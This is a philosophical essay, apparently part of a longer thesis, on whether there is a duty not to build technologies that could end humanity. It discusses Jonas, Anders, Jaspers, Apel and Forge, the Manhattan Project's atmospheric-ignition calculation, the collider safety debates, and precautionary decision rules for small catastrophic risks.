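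The word "genuine" widens the rule to cover technologies that would keep people alive but change what they are. Jonas worried about drugs and electrodes to control behaviour, for example, and the genetic redesign of future people. He meant the rule for public policy, because private acts rarely have effects on this scale. A scientist deciding whether to join a weapons project therefore cannot get the answer from the rule alone, and has to work out how much of a collective duty falls on one person.

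Jonas exaggerates how short-sighted older ethics was. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, points out that Kant called it a crime against human nature to stop later generations from deciding important questions for themselves, and Burke had already counted the unborn as partners in society. But Kant and Burke assumed there would be later generations. Jonas is right that before people could end humanity, nobody needed a rule requiring it to exist.

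Jonas's rule does not depend on how good the future would be. He says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. His argument therefore does not need the large numbers of future lives that Parfit's followers rely on, and doubts about those numbers do not weaken it. But he has to explain where the duty comes from.

### Purpose in nature and the newborn child

In 1972 Jonas had no explanation. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. Science had taught people to see nature as having no values, and he wondered whether any ethics could control such powers without a sense of the sacred. He gave his answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

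Jonas starts with metabolism. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but a living thing has to keep taking in matter from its surroundings or it dies. Every organism is therefore working to stay alive, and in that sense its own existence matters to it. Jonas concludes that purposes are part of nature and not something people read into it.

He then claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". Anyone who tries to deny this is pursuing a purpose in doing so. Human beings are special because only they can take responsibility for others, and Jonas thinks that anyone who can have responsibility has it. As people gain power over all life on earth, they become responsible for it.

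Jonas uses the example of a newborn baby to show that a fact can carry a demand. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he writes that the baby's "mere breathing" obliges everyone nearby to take care of it. The baby has made no bargain and can offer nothing in return. Its parents owe it care because it is helpless and in their power, and future generations are in our power too.

However, unlike a newborn baby, future generations do not yet exist. A review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books objects that people who do not yet exist cannot claim any rights on which to base our duties. Jonas answers that parents' one-way responsibility for their children is the model for all responsibility. This shows that a duty need not be mutual, but not that we can have a duty to bring people into existence. Jonas ultimately bases his argument on a responsibility to "the idea of Man" rather than on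 the claims of future individuals. On this view, we must secure humanity's existence even if no particular person could complain of its absence.

Jonas also argues that because there could be no obligations without people, the first obligation must be to make sure there are people. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the fact that obligations depend on people doesn't show that people are obliged to continue existing. Similarly, a football match needs players, but the rules don't oblige anyone to go on playing.

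### Why nobody may gamble with humanity

The part of Jonas's theory closest to premise 3 is his axiom that nobody may stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on the outcome of an action, which Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*.

Jonas accepts some risk, since almost every action is partly a gamble and other people often share the losses. He allows that a political leader may stake even a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but not merely to make life better. People may also risk their own lives, and he concedes that suicide may sometimes be permissible. But he says that humanity as a whole never has a right to suicide.

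Jonas gives two reasons. First, future people cannot consent to never existing or to living dehumanised lives, and he thinks it would be almost insane to assume that they would. Second, humanity's duty to exist is unconditional, unlike each person's. *Quick and the Dead*, a contribution to the Cold War argument over nuclear disarmament, makes the same distinction. It allows a man to choose his own death only to save other lives, and does not allow him to take part in the suicide of the human race.

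The argument cannot rest on consent alone, because future people also cannot consent to being born or to any of the ordinary risks we leave them. It depends mainly on the unconditional duty, which has consequences that many people will not like. In Finneron-Burns's case, where all couples freely decide to have no children, Jonas would have to say that humanity had done the one thing it is never allowed to do.

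### What fear is for

Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is a three-part method for people who have to decide about a technology whose effects they can't predict. A heuristic is an aid to finding something out.

They must first work out what could go wrong, including in the distant future, using the best available science and their imagination. Jonas regards this as a duty. Next they must let the prospect frighten them. We fear for our own lives without effort, but Jonas says we have to educate ourselves to fear for people we will never meet. Finally, when a forecast of disaster and a forecast of great benefits are both believable, they should give more weight to the forecast of disaster.

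People also learn what they value through fear. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," Jonas writes. Someone who has never thought about what makes a life human may find out by recoiling from a plan to pacify schoolchildren with drugs. A forecast need not be certain to reveal a principle in this way, but when people decide whether to build something, the likelihood of disaster matters a great deal. Dinneen reports the common view that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, which calls for protection against serious threats before anyone has established their probability.

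Jonas did not design this method mainly for nuclear weapons. He thought that plain fear of death would mostly be enough to prevent a nuclear war, and he was more worried about slow disasters caused by growth in production, consumption and population. The history of the bomb suggests that he was too optimistic about fear. The scientists who signed Szilard's petition had helped to build the bomb because they feared a German one. A rule of acting on the worst forecast will not help people much when disaster is forecast both if they build the weapon and if they don't.

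### Anders: making more than we can imagine

Anders, an Austrian philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, explained why people who know what a bomb can do may still feel no duty to stop. His main idea is the gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine, which Fuchs calls the Promethean gap in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, a short 1950s text republished online in 2013, Anders says that we can repent the murder of one man and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but that killing a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". Conscience depends on picturing what an act will do, so we feel less restraint as the act gets larger and harder to picture.

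Anders's remedy resembles Jonas's. He thought people should stretch their imaginations until they can grasp what they are doing, and have the courage to be afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes this as a rational fear that guides action and quotes his advice to "frighten thy neighbor as thyself".

Anders also argues against making the bomb. A means serves an end, he says, but a nuclear war would destroy every end anyone might fight it for. He concludes that the bomb is not a means, and that we should not let people manufacture it as if it were a refrigerator or a pistol. He also adapts Kant's rule to objects, telling people to have only those things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own and as a general law. Anders thinks an official in charge of atomic weapons should examine the weapons rather than his conscience, where he might find nothing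 very wicked.

The claim that the bomb can't be a means is true of a war that kills everyone, but not of every nuclear weapon, since the United States used two in 1945 for a specific goal and survived to benefit from it. Defenders of deterrence also argue that they want the weapons only as a threat. Anders replied that nobody has ever made a thing purely to not use it, though he admitted that a threat is sometimes enough.

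Anders wanted to stop the tests, then stop production, and then destroy the existing bombs, but he warned at the end of the text that none of this would end the danger. Like Schell, he thought that people would always know how to make the weapons, because nobody can destroy a blueprint. He concluded that the goal has to be never to use the bomb, on any day when we could, rather than not to have it, since in a sense we always will. On this view, a duty not to build a technology that people have already invented is only part of a duty that never ends. Anders's point gives special importance to technologies that nobody has yet worked out how to make, because no blueprint for them exists.

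### Jaspers: survival is not the only value

Jaspers, a psychiatrist turned philosopher, gave a radio talk about the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book in 1958. According to Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, Jaspers thought humanity was likely to destroy itself. He wanted states to give up some of their sovereignty to treaties and shared institutions, but doubted that this would be enough to get rid of the bomb. He argued that politicians can act responsibly only in a society of responsible people, so everyone had to change, beginning with ordinary matters such as not lying.

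Unlike Jonas and Anders, Jaspers set a second danger beside the bomb's threat to human life, namely totalitarian rule, which threatened the kind of life that is worth living. He had lived through the Nazi years in Germany with a Jewish wife, and he rejected the idea that people must survive on any terms. In the book published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he wrote that people may stake life for the sake of a life worth living, and he meant all human life as well as their own.

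Jonas's axiom flatly forbids this. He could answer that humanity may one day free itself from a tyranny, whereas it cannot recover from extinction. The regime that Jaspers had lived under, for example, lasted twelve years. But this answer fails if a tyranny could make itself permanent. Such a lock-in would also be an existential catastrophe, and it would destroy the "essence" of humanity, which Jonas's axiom is supposed to protect along with its existence. If people could prevent one of these disasters only by risking the other, the axiom would forbid both choices. Jaspers at least admitted that the two dangers might conflict, but he gave no rule for deciding between them. His view would also let a nation build almost any weapon, so long as it believed that its enemy threatened to end freedom forever.

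Bousquet (2024) argues in *Nuclear existentialism* that Anders and Jaspers share a questionable faith in fear. Both hoped that terror of the bomb would awaken people and lead them to a higher kind of freedom. But frightened people may also give up or demand more weapons. Anders and Jaspers show that people are unlikely to think about the danger unless they fear it, but not that fear will produce restraint.

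### Can nature tell us what to do?

Jonas's critics often charge him with deriving an "ought" from an "is". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals move from statements about how things are to statements about how they ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Jonas seems to do this when he argues from the fact that organisms strive to stay alive to the claim that life ought to continue.

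Jonas replied that his critics have a metaphysical theory of their own. According to an account in Philosophy World Democracy, he held that the separation of fact from value comes from a modern picture of nature as worthless in itself, and that nobody has to accept this picture. Farrell defends him along similar lines. The reply is fair, but showing that his opponents have made an assumption doesn't show that his own is true.

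Even if there are purposes in nature, it is hard to derive a duty from them. The parasite that causes malaria also strives to survive, and few people think it would be wrong to wipe it out. Jonas can answer that human beings matter more because only they can be responsible for anything. But then his argument relies on a judgment about the special value of human beings, and no longer on biology.

In an endnote that Dinneen highlights, Jonas partly admits this, conceding that his axiom about purpose exploits a preference people already have. I think this suggests that the best way to defend his position is to stop trying to derive it.

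Every moral theory starts from a judgment it can't prove, such as that agony is bad. "Humanity should continue" may be as good a starting point as any, but someone who doesn't find it obvious will have no reason to accept it.

### Apel and the people who cannot speak

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel wanted a firmer foundation, and published a long response to Jonas, *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987). Apel helped to found discourse ethics, the theory that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. He defended this standard without relying on a theory about purpose in nature. He thought that people who argue seriously already treat one another as equals who deserve reasons, so they can't consistently reject it.

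Apel agreed that humanity should be protected. He held that people who argue must want the real community of human beings to survive, since no better community could grow without it. But he objected to how Jonas justified and applied the duty. Burckhart's *Ethik der Verantwortung* (2012), written from Apel's point of view, contrasts one-sided kinds of ethics with one that considers the interests of everybody who shares in life. Parents decide for a baby because it can't speak, but most people who would bear the burdens of restraint can, and Jonas's model gives them little say. Chernilo makes a related point about poor people, who may need to use up resources now to live decent lives at all. Jonas forbids us to sacrifice the future, but he doesn't say how much he would let us ask of poor people to protect it.

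Apel has the stronger argument on this point. Jonas's best reply is that the unborn can't join any discussion, so somebody has to speak for them, and our relation to them will be one-sided whatever theory we adopt. Apel's theory also has the same gap as contractualism, since people who never exist cannot reject anything. And people who argue may well assume that the discussion could continue after them, yet have no duty to make sure that it does.

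### Rule by the wise

Jonas said in 1972 that "the non-existent has no lobby", and he came to doubt that democracies could restrain themselves. According to Chernilo, he was too impressed by central planning in the socialist countries and favoured a benevolent technocracy as the lesser evil. He considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie".

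Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as part of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a tyranny to scare people into changing their habits while they still have a choice. The defence is ingenious, but it is also reasonable to take Jonas literally. The Claremont Review of Books is more reassuring, reporting that he judged Marxist governments in practice to be just as infatuated with technology as their rivals.

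A better reply separates the duty from Jonas's politics. His imperative is about what to protect, not who should govern, and a permanent tyranny would itself violate it. Anders had much the same fears but drew the opposite political lesson. He thought generals and politicians were no more competent than anyone else to decide about the end of the world, so everyone had the same right and duty to raise the alarm. The Manhattan Project supports his view, since a small circle made the decisions in secret.

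### Gambling by not building

The hardest problem for Jonas's ban is that people can also gamble with humanity by not building something. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the earth, and the only way to deflect it carried a small risk of destroying everyone. Deflecting it and leaving it alone would both put humanity at stake, so a rule against ever gambling with humanity would forbid both.

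Jonas's own remarks about political leaders suggest a solution. He objected most strongly to gambles to improve an already tolerable life. So we could read the ban as forbidding anyone to endanger humanity for ordinary benefits, such as wealth or convenience. When people build something to avert an equally terrible danger, they have to compare the risks.

The comparison will often favour restraint. Ord puts the total natural risk at no more than one in 10,000 per century. A technology that removed all of that risk but carried a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity itself would have to work for about ten centuries to offset the danger it added. Dangers from other people are much harder to compare, because each side can say that its weapon is the remedy.

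Read in this way, the ban is no longer absolute, but premise 3 needs only a duty that *ordinary* advantages do not override.

### Reaching the duty without metaphysics

The view that it is wrong to risk the end of humanity may not depend on Jonas's argument. Ordinary morality already contains a duty not to expose other people to serious danger for one's own benefit. A man who stores explosives in the basement of a block of flats to save the rent on a warehouse wrongs his neighbours even if nothing ever explodes, and the money he saves does not excuse him. Building a technology that could kill everyone exposes all of humanity to serious danger.

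This argument gives premise 3 a firm basis that even someone with a person-affecting view can accept. But like the other arguments that count only people who exist or will exist anyway, it is much weaker when the chance of disaster is very small.

The idea of trusteeship, which resembles Ord's debt to the past, goes further. It holds that we keep what we have inherited in trust for those who come next. A trustee may not risk the whole fund on one bet, even at good odds, although an owner may do so with his own money. This explains Jonas's contrast between staking one's own life and staking humanity, without any theory about purpose in nature.

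The comparison with trusteeship also has a limit. Lawyers can set up a trust for grandchildren who have not yet been born, but the trustee has no duty to see that anyone has grandchildren. The comparison therefore supports a duty not to ruin what later generations would inherit, but gives less support to a duty to ensure that there are later generations. Defending that stronger duty still requires something like Jonas's first command or Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

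John Forge, an Australian philosopher, makes a case against weapons research that relies on neither of these. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he starts from the rule that people may not harm others without justification. Weapons are designed to do harm, so the people who design them give others the means to harm and must justify doing so. The usual justification is that the weapon will prevent worse harm, by defending a country or deterring its enemies. But a design outlasts the situation its makers had in mind. Other people can copy, steal or sell it, and because its makers cannot know who will use it decades later, or for what, Forge concludes that they can't justify the work.

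The atomic bomb fits his argument closely. Scientists built it out of fear of Germany, but the United States dropped it on Japan, and within twenty years four other countries had tested their own.

Forge's case applies to research, the earliest stage at which anyone could refrain, and to individual scientists, to whom Jonas's imperative applies only indirectly. It doesn't depend on extinction, so it counts against rifles as well as hydrogen bombs. Many people will think it rules out too much. A country under attack may need better weapons, and if its engineers refuse to design them, people may die who would otherwise have lived. Forge can reply that engineers foresee the present war much more clearly than the later ones in which other people will use their designs. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the later harm is always greater. The argument is most convincing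 for weapons that could kill on a scale no defence would justify.

It also does not cover technologies that nobody designs to do harm. A biologist who alters a virus to make a vaccine is not doing weapons research, however dangerous the virus would be if it escaped. The biologist still has a duty not to endanger others, but what that duty requires depends on how likely an escape is and how many people it could kill.

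## How small a chance of catastrophe is enough

Under Premise 4, the duty not to risk humanity's future holds even when the probability of losing it is small or unknown. In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, physicists first had to decide in practice whether such a risk was reason enough to stop.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicist Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, who recounts it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In Bethe's account, about eight physicists were working together at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. With enough heat, two nitrogen nuclei might collide and turn into carbon and oxygen, releasing energy that would heat the air around them until it reacted too. The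 reaction could then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Bethe worked out whether the nuclei could react this way and found it "incredibly unlikely".

Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. The reactions produce energy, but hot electrons radiate it away, and the radiation escapes without keeping the air hot because air is so transparent to it.

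Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most dangerous kind. Even on these assumptions, more energy would be lost than gained at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which they found disquieting. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could make the air that hot, and in such a large fireball another effect would drain energy from the electrons and put the fire out.

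The report is less confident at the end. It does not rule out a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it calls for more work because its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. It gives no probability of disaster.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), she reported that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the world proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth as large. Compton also told Buck that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

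Bethe gave two explanations of the figure. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, he suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because the story showed him gambling with the planet and he never corrected it in the roughly three years before he died. But nothing in LA-602 could have produced such a number, so if the story is true, it is evidence of how much risk Compton would accept rather than of the actual risk.

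About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who would stop at four in a million and go ahead at two is deciding how much risk the bomb is worth. That is incompatible with Jonas's ban on wagering humanity, even though Compton's remark about the Nazis sounds like that ban.

It is hard to see what entitled him to decide that. Physicists were the right people to estimate the probability of disaster, but they had no special knowledge of what probability was acceptable. The people at risk included citizens of neutral countries and every child alive, and wartime secrecy prevented anyone from consulting them.

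Bethe would have said that nobody needed to set an acceptable chance of catastrophe, because known physics had already shown that the air could not catch fire. At the test he worried only that part of the bomb he had helped to design might fail. This is a good defence if the calculation was sound, but if there was some chance that it wasn't, somebody still had to decide whether that chance was small enough.

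### Three rules and one example

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that lets wheat and rice grow without fertiliser. Over the next century it would save 500,000 people from starving. Biologists have also described how it could mutate and kill plants everywhere, which would lead to the deaths of all 8 billion people. They put the chance at one in 100,000. May the company release it?

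One rule is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 500,000 lives saved, so under this rule the company should release the bacterium. It should hold back only if the risk is above one in 16,000. But if we also count the 100 trillion people who might live over the next million years, the expected loss rises to a billion lives, and release is justified only if the risk is below one in 200 million. Expected value gives an exact threshold, but one that depends very heavily on what one thinks of premise 2.

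Expected value also needs a probability to work with. The biologists' figure may be little better than a guess, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for cases like that in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It is based on maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second is 99 percent certain to pay 15. Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

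1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could turn out unacceptably badly.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The worst result of releasing the bacterium is that everyone dies, and the worst result of withholding it is that 500,000 people starve. Under maximin, the company should withhold it. The third condition clearly holds, the fourth holds because the biologists have described how the disaster would happen, and the first holds if their figure is a guess. But the second condition fails, because everyone should care a great deal about half a million lives. So the company can't use Gardiner's rule to decide. If farmers could feed the same people by paying more for fertiliser, the bacterium would only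 make food cheaper. All four conditions could then hold, in which case the company should withhold it.

The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that we can do without Gardiner's rule. He says that when we know nothing about the probabilities, we can treat all the outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value, which gives the same answer wherever the rule applies and also works elsewhere. But this would mean giving the end of plant life a fifty percent chance merely because nobody had measured the probability, which is an odd way to represent ignorance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's rule fits our intuitions about caution less well than the varied practices navigators use to stay safe. That may be true of navigation, but sailors learned many of those practices from earlier shipwrecks, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

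The reason for giving extra weight to the worst case also matters. If the reason is that the odds are unknown, the case for caution weakens once someone produces a believable estimate. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) finds a better basis in risk-avoidance, which means caring more about how badly things could go than about how well, even when the odds are known. On that view, the company may have reason to withhold the bacterium even if the figure of one in 100,000 is reliable.

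A third kind of rule depends on who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. The company and the farmers might accept the danger for the sake of the harvest, but billions of other people have not agreed to it. Simon Caney, writing about climate change, argues that if one course of action might plausibly violate basic rights and another would not, people must choose the second, however unlikely the violation is. He adds that the people who gain from the risk are often not the people who would suffer from it.

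Caney's rule has the same limit as Gardiner's. The company must withhold the bacterium if farmers can feed everyone without it. But if they can't, the people who would starve without it also have a right to life, so neither option protects everyone's rights.

A strict demand for consent would also forbid far too much, including driving, since drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. The usual solution is to let people impose small risks on one another as part of a practice that benefits everyone. Pedestrians, for example, also rely on ambulances and delivery vans. This exception might allow the bacterium if it benefited everyone and legislatures around the world had approved it after a public debate. Such approval is a poor substitute for consent, and the unborn can't give even that, but it is much more than anyone sought in 1945.

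### When the safety argument is wrong

All three rules need some judgment about whether the danger is real, and for new technologies that judgment usually comes from an expert report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not take a very low probability in such a report at face value. The figure is the probability of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

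P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

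One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide errors into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when a spacecraft was lost because one team used imperial units and another used metric. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Bikini test, which dropped fallout on the Japanese fishermen, expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

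Official estimates of risk can also be too low because an organisation wants them to be. NASA managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle flights, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes how managers overruled the engineers who had warned them not to launch the shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members.

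A mistake in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. The formula also explains why extremely small figures mean little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on catastrophic risks spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Physics might imply such a number, but nobody can be that sure they have applied the physics correctly.

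The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so an error in LA-602 would not mean that the air had a one in a thousand chance of catching fire. If that figure were one in a billion instead, the second term would fall to one in a trillion, and the report's original estimate would hardly change. The formula therefore can't establish how large a risk is, but it shows that experts who want to rely on a tiny probability have to explain why the world would probably survive if their argument were wrong.

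### Kent and the colliders

In 1999 newspapers asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the earth. The fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets exist, some have a negative charge, and the collider could make one of these that lasted, that strangelet might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet. Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that they reported that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe, that the evidence also ruled it out, and that there was no reason for delay.

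One piece of evidence was that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays with energies like those in the collider. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to argue that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, a limit they called "safe and stringent".

Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk of killing everyone is at least as bad. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described a much higher limit, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", which Kent thought no sane person would say to the public. After he complained, a revised version left out the reassuring remarks and said it was not trying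 to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, though, the US government had allowed the collider to start partly because of the first version. The most cautious limit in the revised version still allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He gave no good reason, and insurers and safety regulators routinely make similar calculations. But Kent himself stresses that the 120 deaths are a ceiling, not an estimate. The evidence was consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what the physicists believed on theoretical grounds. Kent's criticism applies to people who offered the ceiling as sufficient reassurance.

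To find a better standard, Kent looked at Britain's nuclear waste rules, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is about one in a thousand trillion (10<sup>-15</sup>) per year for an accident that kills 6 billion people. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to 10<sup>-22</sup>.

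Kent's standard is consistent, but combined with the formula of Ord and colleagues it is almost impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, a laboratory would have to show that the risk is below one in a trillion even if the argument is flawed. No one can show that for physics that nobody understands yet, so the standard would forbid nearly any experiment for which someone had described a believable way it could end the world. Kent knew that people would call the standard utopian, and replied that the laboratories had hardly tried to lower their upper limits on the risk, and could have done more theoretical work and started with cautious trial runs.

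Some physicists at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". It would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe us out, which Kent puts at around one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

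His most useful proposals are that officials agree on an acceptable risk limit before anyone plans the experiment, and that some of the judges have nothing to gain from it. In his earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also asks for someone to play devil's advocate, because scientists normally ignore ideas with a 1 percent chance of being right, but here even a one in a million chance of error is alarming.

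A later discovery supports both Kent and the physicists, because the experts had missed a serious flaw in the argument from cosmic rays, but their conclusion still held after it was corrected. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting the mistake, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

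The main fear about CERN's Large Hadron Collider was that it would create black holes, and physicists answered it with a series of arguments. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If one of these arguments were mistaken, the others would still hold. Using several independent arguments is the best practical answer to the problem of flawed arguments, though Ord and colleagues still thought the case needed more work from people outside physics.

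### How much evidence makes a threat?

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn these concerns into policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, lawyers and activists drew up a stronger version at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. It says that when an activity threatens harm, people *should* take precautions even before science has fully established the cause, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

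The philosopher Neil Manson objects to an extreme version of the precautionary principle that he calls the catastrophe principle, which would require people to give up any activity that might, for all they know, cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare his objection with a reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all we know, there is a God who punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, withholding the bacterium might lead to a famine, the famine to a nuclear war, and the war to extinction. So if a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid releasing the bacterium, it is also enough to forbid withholding it.

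Manson is right about mere possibilities, and Ord and colleagues accept the point when they answer the complaint that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way it would, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel when somebody can describe how one option would lead to disaster but nobody can for the other. Premise 4 therefore needs a limit. The duty may hold when the probability is unknown, but only if there is a credible account of how the disaster would happen.

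Turner and Hartzell argue that it is hard to say what counts as a credible threat. If almost any suspicion is enough, Manson's objection returns, but if the principle requires solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. They think no version can be made more precise without becoming less plausible. But courts manage with terms like "reasonable doubt", which nobody has defined exactly either. LA-602 suggests what a workable test might look like. Teller could name the reaction, and his colleagues could name the quantities that would determine whether it spread. That made the threat credible enough to investigate, and the investigation gave them good reason to dismiss it.

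Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes a similar charge against strong versions of the principle. If regulators must act against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they can do nothing, because regulation carries risks too. A ban on a pesticide may raise the price of fruit, and people who eat less fruit may become ill. On this view, people can act on the principle only if they fail to notice the risks on one side.

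The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that few defenders want precautions against *every* risk, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. It cites Daniel Steel, who examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation or only a mild measure, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Sunstein accepts a special principle for catastrophes. A rule that covers only the end of humanity won't affect most decisions, including the one about the pesticide. But Sunstein's charge still holds when both options could plausibly end in extinction. People then have to compare the two risks, as in the asteroid case.

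### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Someone who multiplies probabilities by losses can end up acting on a very improbable claim because the claimed loss is so large. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause an unimaginable disaster unless you hand over your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always describe a disaster large enough to outweigh your doubts. The largest estimates of humanity's future raise the same problem. If 10<sup>38</sup> minds could live in a single century, a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of preventing them amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, which could be enough to rule out almost any action.

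Letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide could also require almost anything, because there will be such a probability on each side. Kent concedes that a collider has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of future people, and a chance like that could outweigh a risk of 10<sup>-15</sup>. Models that trade risk against benefit therefore become very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows.

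Ignoring any probability below some cut-off, say one in a million, is dangerous as a policy, though people do it every day. If a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with a chance of just under one in a million of ending the world, the total risk is about one in a thousand, even though each experiment is below the cut-off. A limit would therefore have to apply to all such experiments together, and somebody would have to divide it among the laboratories.

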